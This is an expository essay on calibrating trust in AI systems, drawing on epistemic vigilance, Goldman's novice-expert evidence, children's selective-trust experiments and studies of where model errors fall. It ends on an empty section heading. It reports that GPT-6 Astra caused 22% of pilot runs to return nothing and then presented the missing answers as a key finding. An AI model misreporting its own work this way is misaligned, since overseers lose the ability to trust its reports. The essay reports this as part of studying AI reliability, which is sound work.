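# How people judge where an AI system can be trusted, and why cues learned from other people mislead

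## What people go by when they trust a source on a new task

People learn much of what they know from others and can check only a little of it. When a source takes on a task it has not done before, they have to guess whether it will get the answer right from cues like how often it was right before, how hard those earlier questions were, and how sure it sounds. Psychologists call it selective trust when people prefer to learn from one source over another because of evidence about how reliable each one is. People developed these cues by judging other people, but many of the sources they now consult are AI systems, which succeed and fail on different tasks than people do.

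On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof's size at 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

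In the same month, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried six recent models on work that its own staff do. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any of the tasks, even though the six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The proof and the failed office work may have involved different versions of Claude. Still, Epoch's staff would put a great deal of trust in a new colleague who had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the same trust in an AI system would have been misplaced.

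An earlier round of the Epoch test, on earlier models, shows the failures more clearly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, so 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, produced a graphic too crowded to read. But it draws basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it.

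Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considered the possibility that whatever produced the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In that case, an AI system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. Some hold that people can trust only other people and merely rely on devices. *Caveat Usor*, a paper on trust in AI, takes a middle position. It accepts that some forms of trust require feelings, motives or a moral standing that current AI systems lack, but it also describes a less demanding form, trust as an unquestioning attitude. To trust a system in this sense is to have stopped asking whether its answers in a given domain are right. This is the form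 that matters when someone is deciding whether to check an answer, and it applies to a chatbot as well as to a doctor.

Relying on a system means acting on its output, which people may do whether or not they say they trust it. A user may call a chatbot unreliable but still paste its answer into an email, or praise it and then check every line. An experiment that uses only questionnaires, or only observes people's choices, therefore measures either stated trust or reliance, but not both.

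Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a source is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration differs from accuracy. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, but their answers are useless. A source that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain is poorly calibrated, though most people would prefer it to the coin tosser. Calibration becomes valuable when confidence varies from answer to answer, because the listener can then tell which answers to check.

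### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them before they accept it. Some of these mechanisms check the source and others check the content. They are now usually called epistemic vigilance, after the paper.

A trustworthy source must be competent, meaning that it has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that it intends to share that information with this audience. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Ideally, a listener would decide how much to trust a source separately for each topic and situation. That takes mental effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely on general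 impressions of competence and trustworthiness instead. People form these impressions from very little information. In a study by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, participants judged faces after a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated with ratings made without a time limit at 0.73 for trustworthiness and 0.52 for competence.

Sperber and colleagues regard dishonesty as a greater danger than incompetence. They argue that other people are mistaken no more often than we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people, and that others know things we do not. Relying even blindly on their competence would therefore benefit us on average. However, their interests rarely coincide exactly with ours, and sometimes a speaker does best by misleading us. This is a good argument about people, but its first step fails for an AI system, which does not belong to the "we" and whose mistakes need not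 resemble ours in number or kind. Its competence on the particular task therefore becomes a pressing worry even where nobody intends to deceive, and a general impression is a poor way to judge that competence.

People can judge whether a claim is believable regardless of who makes it. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, and a conflict with them is a sign that something may be wrong. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you know that people finish medical training later than that, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. Whether you reject Lucy's claim or change your mind about Gil depends on how much you trust her and how sure you were about him. A speaker who expects to be doubted can also give an argument, which lets the listener be persuaded by its premises instead of taking the conclusion on trust.

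Listeners can accept a logical proof even from an untrustworthy source, because they can check the proof itself. That is how mathematicians could accept Alpöge's proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it. They then ran the proof through several checking programs, some written by third parties and in different programming languages. They ran these checks on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere. Nobody had to judge Claude's general competence. Epoch's tasks can't be checked this way. A person has to judge whether a research plan is sensible or a graphic gets its point across, and the people who most want to delegate such work are often the least able or willing to judge it.

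Researchers disagree about how vigilant people are in practice. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in the 1990s that the mind accepts statements first and examines them afterwards. Their participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the falsity of a statement about a Monishna has no consequences for anyone, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. They cite a later experiment by Uri Hasson and colleagues, which used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. The objection is reasonable, but it also implies that vigilance takes effort and that people try to limit that effort.

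*Caveat Usor* recommends that people trust AI but stay vigilant, meaning ready to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. This advice is sensible, but it protects users only against errors that come with a visible sign, and a user who reads those signs as they would read a person's may miss them.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The content check is weakest for a novice, who has few relevant beliefs for a claim to clash with. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how such a person can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. An expert, in his definition, has a large stock of true beliefs about a domain and also the skill to apply them to new questions in it. The novice cannot observe that skill directly but can look for evidence of five kinds:

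- The arguments that each expert gives for one view and against the other. A novice may be unable to judge the premises and still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them.
- The agreement of other experts. Numbers count only as far as the others judged independently. If a disciple would repeat the master's opinion whether or not it was true, the disciple's agreement adds no evidence.
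- Appraisals by people who are able to judge expertise, including the appraisals that stand behind degrees and licences.
- The experts' interests and biases on the question, such as who pays them.
- The experts' track records, meaning how often they were right on past questions.

Goldman thought that a source's track record might be the best evidence a novice can get. Judging that record seems to require the expertise the novice lacks, since someone has to say which past answers were right. Goldman replies that many claims become checkable with time. For example, people who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check a prediction by looking up on the day. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before.

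All five kinds of evidence have counterparts for AI, and some are weaker than they look. Several models may agree because their developers trained them on much the same text, which makes them less independent than several people would be. A benchmark score is the nearest thing a model has to a diploma, but Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index fell short of the standard for an employee.

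A standing objection to Goldman's list is that using it well already takes expertise. The novice has to know which degrees matter, whether two experts judged independently, and whether the questions in a track record are similar enough to the present one. The last of these matters most for AI, because a track record covers other tasks and is evidence about a new one only under some assumption about how success on one task relates to success on another.

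### Why trust carries over between tasks for people

The assumption mostly holds among people because human abilities correlate. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern, now called the positive manifold, across many mental tests. The correlations are well below 1, so a good mathematician may still spell badly. An impressive performance on one task therefore justifies higher expectations on others, but not equally high ones. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, for example, the best simple guess is that a person two standard deviations above average on one is one standard deviation above average on the other.

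Skills also build on one another. People learn to multiply before they learn calculus, and medical students must pass anatomy before they operate. A person's success at an advanced task is therefore evidence that they have the earlier skills, even if no one has seen them use those skills.

Finally, tasks that are hard for one person tend to be hard for others. Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, usually measured as the share of people who fail it. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch built a simple model on this regularity. Each person has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *d*, and the chance that the person succeeds is

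1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)).

The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. For example, a stranger might be equally likely to be weak (*a* = −1) or strong (*a* = 2), and the tasks might be an easy one (*d* = −1) and a hard one (*d* = 2). Before seeing any results, an observer should give the stranger a 73% chance of solving the easy task. If the stranger then solves the hard task, the odds that the stranger is strong rise to more than ten to one, and the chance of solving the easy task rises to 91%. If the stranger instead fails the easy task, the chance of solving the hard one falls from 27% to 9%.

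These are large changes from a single observation, but they are reasonable for a human stranger. They depend on the tasks having the same order of difficulty for whoever attempts them. If tasks with a low *d* for people can have a high *d* for the source, then its solving the hard task is weak evidence that it can solve the easy one.

### Competence profiles and the jagged frontier

A competence profile is the pattern of tasks at which a person or system succeeds and fails. For AI systems, the boundary between success and failure often does not follow what people find easy or hard, and researchers call this uneven boundary a jagged frontier. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) credits the image to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023. In their field experiment, AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that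 looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the unevenness is local and hard to see from outside, so a small change in the wording or format of a request can turn a success into a failure. A model may therefore do very well on average and still be difficult to use.

The table compares an imagined person with an imagined AI system on tasks ordered from easiest to hardest for people. All the entries are invented.

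| Task | Share of people who fail | Imagined person | Imagined AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two charts is easier to read | 10% | succeeds | fails |
| Find the duplicate in a list of expenses | 25% | succeeds | succeeds |
| Notice that an experiment failed because of a wrong setting | 60% | succeeds | fails |
| Write a program that draws an interactive chart | 90% | succeeds | succeeds |
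| Prove a new theorem in number theory | over 99% | fails | succeeds |

An observer who sees the person write the program and infers that they can do the three easier tasks is right about all three. If the observer sees the AI system prove the theorem and makes the same inference about the other four tasks, two of the predictions are wrong. Predictions based on failure are less accurate still. The system cannot tell which chart is easier to read, but it succeeds at three of the four harder tasks. Predicting success only on tasks close in difficulty to a known success doesn't help either, because the system can do the expenses task but fails at both the next easier and the next harder one.

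Even a total score is less informative for the AI system than for a person. If a source follows the human order of difficulty strictly, its score out of five shows which tasks it got right, since a score of four means it got the four easiest. Only six profiles of right and wrong answers are possible, one for each score from zero to five. If a source follows no order, 32 profiles are possible, and ten of them give a score of three. With 50 tasks, the number of possible profiles is 51 for the first source and about a million billion for the second. Real people and models fall between these extremes, and researchers have measured how closely models' errors follow human difficulty. The further a model departs from the human order, the more of its profile a user has to learn task by task.

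Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of late 2025 for a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, which a novice programmer might find hard, but most often they set up invalid positions on it. A novice would at least have checked that the app served its purpose. Mineault and colleagues expected later models to fix this particular fault, but they saw a more general cause. In their explanation, models learn from the recorded products of human thought, such as text, which carry little trace of the self-monitoring people did while producing them.

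The length of a task can mislead people in the same way. If a system gets each step of a job right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. A system that completes half of all day-long jobs would then complete a quarter of two-day jobs and about 3% of five-day jobs. Mineault and colleagues estimate that, for models since GPT-4, success falls off somewhat more gradually than this formula predicts as tasks get longer. Human success falls off more gradually still, since people notice errors and recover from them. Someone who has watched a model finish a long job will therefore tend to expect too much of it on a much longer one if they judge it as they would a person.

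The tasks an AI system does badly also change over time, as do the kinds of mistakes it makes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of work and judged that it was still uneven, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. He asked it to rebuild the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the next turned the poems into a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but had detected none of them itself. Mollick was sometimes unsure whether the model's taste or his own instructions were at fault. Such problems are harder for a user to spot than a wrong date, and it is harder to remember them as a rule about what to check.

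Experts also misjudge what AI can do, sometimes by expecting too little. Williams reports that experienced forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. These prize problems include the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050.

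## Preschoolers choosing between informants

Children of three or four already use people's past accuracy to choose whom to learn from. They have far less experience with other people than forecasters and mathematicians, who draw on decades of it when they guess what an AI system can do. For about twenty years, developmental psychologists have studied what young children conclude when an adult gets something right or wrong, and how far they extend that conclusion to other subjects. Most of the experiments are about words, because a child can't learn what an object is called by examining it and has to rely on someone who knows.

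### The standard experiment

In 2004 Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris introduced three- and four-year-olds to two informants, who took turns naming familiar objects. One named everything correctly and the other got everything wrong, calling an apple, say, a house. Then both named an object that the children had never seen. One might call it a dax and the other a wug, and the experimenter asked the child what it was called. Both words were invented, so the children could only go by who had said them. They tended to choose the word used by the informant who had been right before.

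Sobel and Finiasz, in *How Children Learn From Others*, reviewed 63 papers on such experiments, with 6,525 participants in total. Researchers ask each child up to three questions. The endorse question is the one about the dax. For the ask question, the child chooses which informant to ask before the two give their rival names. For the explicit judgment question, the child says which informant is better at naming things. A child's answers to these questions can differ, since a child might adopt the better informant's word without being able to say that she is better. Sobel and Finiasz found selective learning even in the youngest samples, but children understood only later that someone who has been right is a good source of knowledge. Many researchers exclude children who fail the explicit judgment question from their analysis, so their percentages describe only the children who noticed and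 remembered which informant was which.

Preschoolers tend to prefer the accurate informant, but far from always. Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, collected effect sizes from earlier studies. Here the effect size *d* is the children's average score minus the score expected from guessing, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. At age three the median *d* was 0.60 for ask questions and 0.61 for endorse questions. At age four it was 0.80 and 0.96. If the standard deviation were 25 percentage points, three-year-olds would accept the accurate informant's word on endorse questions about 65% of the time and four-year-olds 74%, against 50% for guessing.

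A year later, *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 51 studies with 88 experiments on three- to six-year-olds in three meta-analyses. The first found that children favoured the more knowledgeable informant, and the second found that they favoured the informant with more attractive social characteristics, such as being nice. Both effects were medium to large. The third covered experiments that set the two cues against each other, for example by having the child choose between a mean informant who knew more and a nice one who knew less. Children from four to six consistently preferred the more knowledgeable informant, but three-year-olds showed no reliable preference for that informant. The 2019 review had found a median effect of about zero when social cues interfered (−0.03 for asking and −0.17 for endorsing),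 possibly because that median combines ages that the later analysis separates.

### Three things a child might conclude

The standard experiment can't show what children conclude from an informant's accuracy, because the new task is almost the same as the old one. The child may merely expect an informant who has named things correctly to name the next thing correctly. The child might also form a global impression of her as a good informant and prefer her for everything. Or the child might infer a trait, such as knowing a lot of words, and expect her to do well wherever that trait helps. In all three cases, the child would choose the accurate informant's word, "dax".

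Some psychologists doubt that the child draws any conclusion about the informant. Cecilia Heyes has proposed that children simply pay more attention to the accurate speaker, since her words match what they see, and so learn her new word better. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the order of events. First, 42 five-year-olds watched two speakers point at different unfamiliar objects and each call hers the "Mido". The children then saw one speaker name familiar things correctly while the other called a ball a dog. When asked which object was the Mido, 69% chose the one that the reliable speaker had pointed at, and 74% did so when they saw the objects again without the speakers. Extra attention can't explain this, because the children had no reason to attend more to either speaker when they heard the word. Of the 29 children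 who chose the reliable speaker's object in the first test, 16 explained their choice by saying that she had been right about other things. But children could give that answer whether they had formed a global impression of her or inferred a trait.

In 2015, Jonas Hermes, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy reported two studies that separated the three rules. In one, children chose between a strong puppet and a knowledgeable one, and in the other, between a weak puppet and an ignorant one. They chose a puppet for tasks in five groups, which called for strength and knowledge in different proportions. The children chose the strong puppet for tasks that needed strength and the knowledgeable one for tasks that needed knowledge. With the two incompetent puppets, they avoided the weak one for the strength tasks and the ignorant one for the knowledge tasks. A global impression could not have guided the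 choice between the competent puppets, because both make equally good impressions. Matching past behaviour could not have guided choices on tasks that differed from what the puppets had already done. The pattern held only for children who could say at the end which puppet had which attribute, as expected if the attributes guided their choices.

### Why the pair matters

That result shows that preschoolers can reason from traits, but not whether they usually do, since the experimenters chose pairs for which a global impression was useless. The table gives the choice each rule predicts for a new task that requires knowledge and is unlike anything the puppets have done before.

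| What the child goes by | Strong puppet against weak puppet | Strong puppet against knowledgeable puppet |
|---|---|---|
| Matching past behaviour | no preference | no preference |
| Global impression | strong puppet | no preference |
| Trait reasoning | no preference | knowledgeable puppet |

Hermes (2018) tested 75 preschoolers with two kinds of informant pair. When both informants were highly competent in different things, the children chose the one whose competence suited the task. When only one was competent, they relied on global impressions and preferred that informant even for tasks where the competence was irrelevant. *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) includes this finding in a dual-process account, in which children have both simple heuristics and trait reasoning, and circumstances determine which they use.

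It is less clear that the children made a mistake. They had to choose between two puppets, and their choices don't show how confident they were that one would do better. Suppose that strength and knowledge were very slightly correlated among puppets, at 0.1. The strong puppet would then be a slightly better bet on a knowledge task, so a child who wanted the right answer should pick it every time, just as a child who thought that strength guaranteed knowledge would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to ask how sure the child was or penalize relying on the wrong source.

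### A dog expert and a woman who calls dogs cats

When a study pairs a good informant with a bad one, a child who prefers the good one on a new subject may also be doing so out of either trust in the good one or distrust of the bad one. Koenig and Jaswal, in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, separated these explanations by comparing each informant with an unremarkable one.

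In their first study, 32 three- and four-year-olds watched videos of two women. The experimenter introduced one as an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else. She identified dogs in pictures by breed ("That's a Basenji dog"), while the other woman said things like "That's a brown dog", which was true but took no expertise. Half of the children then heard the women give conflicting names for new dogs, and the other half heard conflicting names for unfamiliar artifacts. For dogs, the children preferred the expert on 64% of the questions, counting both whom they asked and whose name they endorsed. For artifacts, they preferred her on 44%, which was not reliably different from guessing. There was no sign of a halo effect, in which children would treat competence in one domain as a sign of competence in an unrelated one.

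The second study replaced the expert with a woman who, the experimenter said, knew hardly anything about dogs. She called the dogs "Sharpei cat" and "Basenji cat". Her partner only made remarks such as "That's a nice one", which gave no information about what she knew. This time the children preferred the neutral woman on both subjects, on 65% of the questions about dogs and 67% of those about artifacts. Koenig and Jaswal call this a pitchfork effect, the counterpart of the halo effect, in which the children treated incompetence about dogs as a sign of incompetence elsewhere. They connect it to a negativity bias often found in adults, who give bad information about a person more weight than good.

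Only 14 children remained in the artifact group after Koenig and Jaswal excluded those who could not say who the dog expert was, and the 95% confidence interval around the group's 44% runs from roughly 31% to 57%. That rules out a large halo effect but not a slight one. The incompetent woman's mistakes also went beyond a lack of expertise. Someone who knows nothing about breeds still doesn't call a dog a cat, so a child could reasonably suspect that she was bad at naming things in general, or inattentive, or joking. Distrusting her about artifacts would then still be reasoning from a trait, but a broader one than ignorance about dogs. Koenig and Jaswal accept that incompetence is only one of the inferences the children could have drawn.

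Even so, their result helps to explain Hermes's. When one puppet is strong and the other is weak, the weak one has failed at something, and children may prefer the strong puppet on irrelevant tasks because they are avoiding the weak one. When neither informant has failed, as with the dog expert and her less expert partner, children prefer the expert only within her domain. Other experiments are consistent with this explanation. Kathleen Corriveau and colleagues found that three-year-olds treated an accurate informant and a neutral one as equally good, and Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues found that children of that age avoided an informant who had made a single mistake.

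Preschoolers can credit an expert with too much knowledge when asked about him alone, yet still choose sensibly between experts when a better candidate is present. Marjorie Taylor and colleagues told four-year-olds about a boy who was an expert on animals, and asked whether he would know how a carburettor works. The children tended to say yes, though they denied that they or an ordinary classmate would know. But when Donna Lutz and Frank Keil asked three-year-olds to choose between a doctor and a car mechanic, the children picked the mechanic to fix a flat tyre and the doctor to explain a runny nose. Koenig and Jaswal add that Taylor's question was a minor part of a study about something else, and that an expert on all animals may seem to know more than an expert on dogs.

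Accuracy can even influence children's judgments about safety. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, a field study with three- to six-year-olds, strangers gave children accurate or inaccurate information and then tried to get the children to leave with them. Most five- and six-year-olds refused to go with a stranger who had been inaccurate. Accuracy also affected whether younger children went, but less strongly. Refusing was the right decision, but accuracy is poor evidence of safety, because a stranger who means harm can easily say a few true things first. Sperber and colleagues treat competence and benevolence as separate requirements for trust, and these children were using competence to judge benevolence.

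### Robots and voice assistants

Researchers can run the same experiment with a machine in place of one or both adults. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children were more likely to learn new words from a voice assistant or robot that had been accurate. They generally trusted the human, even one who had been wrong.

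Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, found this leniency only among the younger of 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Children of every age trusted an accurate robot as much as an accurate human. The younger children trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate human, while the older ones did not distinguish between the two. Younger children seem to give more weight to a track record when the source is a machine, perhaps because they start with a general trust in adults that a few wrong names don't remove.

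That head start for humans shows up when a child must choose between a competent robot and an incompetent person. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), a small humanoid robot called Nao named familiar objects correctly and a human named them wrongly. Three-year-olds then accepted new words equally often from both, while five-year-olds learned more from the robot. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found much the same with informants that did not speak. Five-year-olds followed accurate robots that showed very little sign of having a mind, while three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to follow the robot. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an earlier study in which young children used accuracy to choose between humanoid robots but did not do so consistently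 with plain machines. The researchers concluded that children's trust in a robot seems to depend on whether they think it has a mind.

When a human and a machine have both been reliable, children sometimes prefer the machine. Stower, Kappas and Sommer found this leaning among 111 children aged three to six who watched videos of a human and a robot. The children thought that an unreliable human had been wrong on purpose, but not an unreliable robot.

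Most sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play a guessing game with either the robot Nao or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a new object, and the child then guessed and learned the answer. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. In the first round, when the children knew nothing about their partner's accuracy, about 61% followed its suggestion, whether the partner was the robot or the woman. Random guessing would have given 33%. After the first wrong answer, between 57% and 68% still followed, depending on the group. After the second, no group was above 43%. A single error after four correct answers therefore did not end the children's trust, which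 seems somewhat at odds with the finding that three-year-olds avoid anyone who has erred once. However, the children in this study were older and had no other informant to choose.

After giving a wrong answer, some partners admitted the mistake, some admitted it and apologised, and some boasted that they had done it deliberately. Older children kept more trust in the robot that apologised than in the woman who did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may take a person's apology as good manners and a robot's as sincere. The robot kept giving wrong answers after it apologised. These comparisons were exploratory, but they show that a machine can gain trust from a social signal unrelated to its accuracy.

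Few of these studies test whether a machine's record in one domain changes trust in another. *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. In its first experiment, 90 children and 30 adults had no track record to go by, and slightly preferred to ask a voice assistant about the names of new objects rather than about social customs. In the second, another 90 children and 30 adults first saw either the assistant or a woman name familiar things wrongly, for instance by calling trousers shoes. Some then had to name new objects, and others had to decide how to behave at the festival of an invented people. Both children and adults preferred the source that had been accurate, and unlike in the first experiment, their preference was about as strong for customs as for names.

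This looks like a pitchfork effect for machines and people alike, but the design makes it hard to be sure. One source was always right and the other always wrong, so the children's preference could reflect trust in the accurate source or distrust of the inaccurate one. The experimenter also told the children beforehand that one source would always be correct, which could have encouraged them to generalize. Mao (2025), in *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots*, found a less uniform pattern among 107 Chinese children aged four to six, who heard a robot and a human disagree about object names, physical science, life science and mathematics. The children mostly preferred the accurate source, especially for object names. In physical science, however, they tended to choose to ask the robot even after it had been inaccurate, but then to accept the human's answer.

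### Knowing which skills go together

Trait reasoning works well when children judge puppets and people, but it depends on knowledge they must get elsewhere. Sobel and Finiasz describe a theory on which children's choice of informants changes with age mainly because they learn more about the world, including when accuracy should generalize broadly and when narrowly. In a 2010 study by David Sobel and Kathleen Corriveau, one informant knew the colour of a pin hidden inside an unfamiliar object, and another knew the colour of a sticker on its back. Four-year-olds later preferred the first as a source for the object's name because they already believed that a thing's insides have more to do with what kind of thing it is. If they had believed this of the outside instead, the same reasoning would have led them to the other informant.

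Children's beliefs about machines are less settled. In *Is the Device Always Right*, Girouard (2021) reported that four- and five-year-olds trusted a new voice assistant to provide personal information about the researcher, while seven- and eight-year-olds trusted it about science and culture. The younger children also saw it as more human than the older children did. They seem to have reasoned from a trait much too broad for the device, something like "knows a lot".

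Older children draw finer distinctions, but they base them on what they know about people. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed six- to nine-year-olds identical-looking robots and described each as having a different kind of mind. One could remember things, make choices and talk. Another could feel happy or sad and tell nice from mean, and a third could get hungry and feel pain. The children trusted the first robot over the second on factual matters but not on social ones, and they preferred the first to the third on both. Differences in how they rated the robots appeared between the ages of seven and eight and grew stronger after that. The children's inferences were sensible given the descriptions, but the descriptions group abilities the way people do when they think about minds, and a real machine that talks well may not remember well.

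Anyone who can tell a Basenji from a Sharpei can tell a dog from a cat, because people learn the easy distinction long before the hard one. People can therefore safely reason from "knows about dogs" when the dog expert is an animal doctor. To reason the same way about a program that names breeds from photographs, they would first have to check whether it ever confuses dogs with cats.

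## Whether model errors follow human difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured how often language models fail at questions that people find easy. They tested models from 2020 to 2023, which newer ones have long since surpassed, but the study is still useful because it separates several problems that people tend to treat as one when they call a model unreliable.

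### Thirty-two models and five kinds of question

The models were ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. The smallest, GPT-3 ada, had 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the most capable was GPT-4. Some were raw models, which had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions or to give answers that people rate highly. Nine of the raw models had a further-trained version of the same size, so Zhou and colleagues could separate the effect of size from that of the extra training.

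| Task | Questions | What makes a question harder | Example, with the share of people expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | more digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | more letters | "efe" (18%), "ngiotuq" (50%) |
| Cities | 2,341 | a less well-known city | the most populous city less than 27 km from Toronto (92%) |
| Science | 1,544 | people's own ratings | what light does when it shines through a diamond (37%) |
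| Transforming text | 730 | longer texts and more edits | find the domain in an email address (39%) |

Only the science questions came with human ratings of difficulty. For the other tasks, Zhou and colleagues surveyed people to find which feature of a question best matched how hard they expected it to be. They then put all the questions on a common scale from 0 to 100, giving the percentage of people expected to fail. This expected difficulty can differ from the percentage who would actually fail, but it suits a study of trust because someone deciding whether to check an answer has only that expectation to guide them.

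However, most of the people surveyed were not experts, and they expected frequent failure. Even rearranging "efe" into "fee" has a difficulty score of 18. So the study's easiest questions are not always ones that everyone can answer.

Every model received every question in 15 different wordings, drawn from or inspired by textbooks, exams and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million answers.

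### Concordance, avoidance and rewording

Most benchmarks divide answers into right and wrong. Zhou and colleagues added a third category, avoidance, for refusals, replies such as "I don't know", and text that did not answer the question.

The first measure was difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model fails more often on tasks that people find harder. Concordance is perfect when a model succeeds on every task up to some level of difficulty and fails on every harder one. If the success rate instead falls along an S-shaped curve as difficulty rises, as in Rasch's model, concordance equals the curve's slope at its steepest point.

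They measured avoidance because a refusal usually does less harm than a wrong answer. Besides counting correct answers, they counted prudent ones, meaning those that were either correct or avoidant. They also took the questions that a model did not get right and calculated the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of avoiding one:

wrong / (wrong + avoidant).

They call a model with a high share ultracrepidarian, an old word for someone who gives opinions on matters beyond their knowledge.

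Prompting stability is the chance that a model's result stays the same when a user rewords the question. It is the average of two probabilities: the chance that a model that is right in one wording is also right in another, and the chance that a model that is not right in one wording is also not right in another. The average is 1 if wording never matters, and 0.5 if success in one wording is unrelated to success in another, because the two probabilities then add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails when a user writes "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =".

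### Errors at every level of difficulty

The models did better on questions that people expected to be easier, and the correlation was high in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. But they still got some easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions of any kind, after a deduction for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

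The larger and further-trained models gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones, because they avoided fewer questions. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so users could not take an answer to a hard question as a sign that the model could handle it. Further training also made models less sensitive to how a question was worded, though each still had questions where the wording mattered. Some wordings that worked well for hard questions produced more errors on easy ones.

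Human checking did not make up for this. In a second survey, participants read models' outputs and marked them as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They accepted wrong answers rarely enough for safe use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are simple to check because a person can see that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq" even if they could not have found the word. On hard questions, participants recognized the difficulty but still often accepted wrong answers.

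Zhou and colleagues did not test models that use outside tools or reason at length before answering. Assistants can now add two 100-digit numbers by running a short program, so the addition results in particular are barely relevant to current products.

### Fewer errors on easy tasks, but not none

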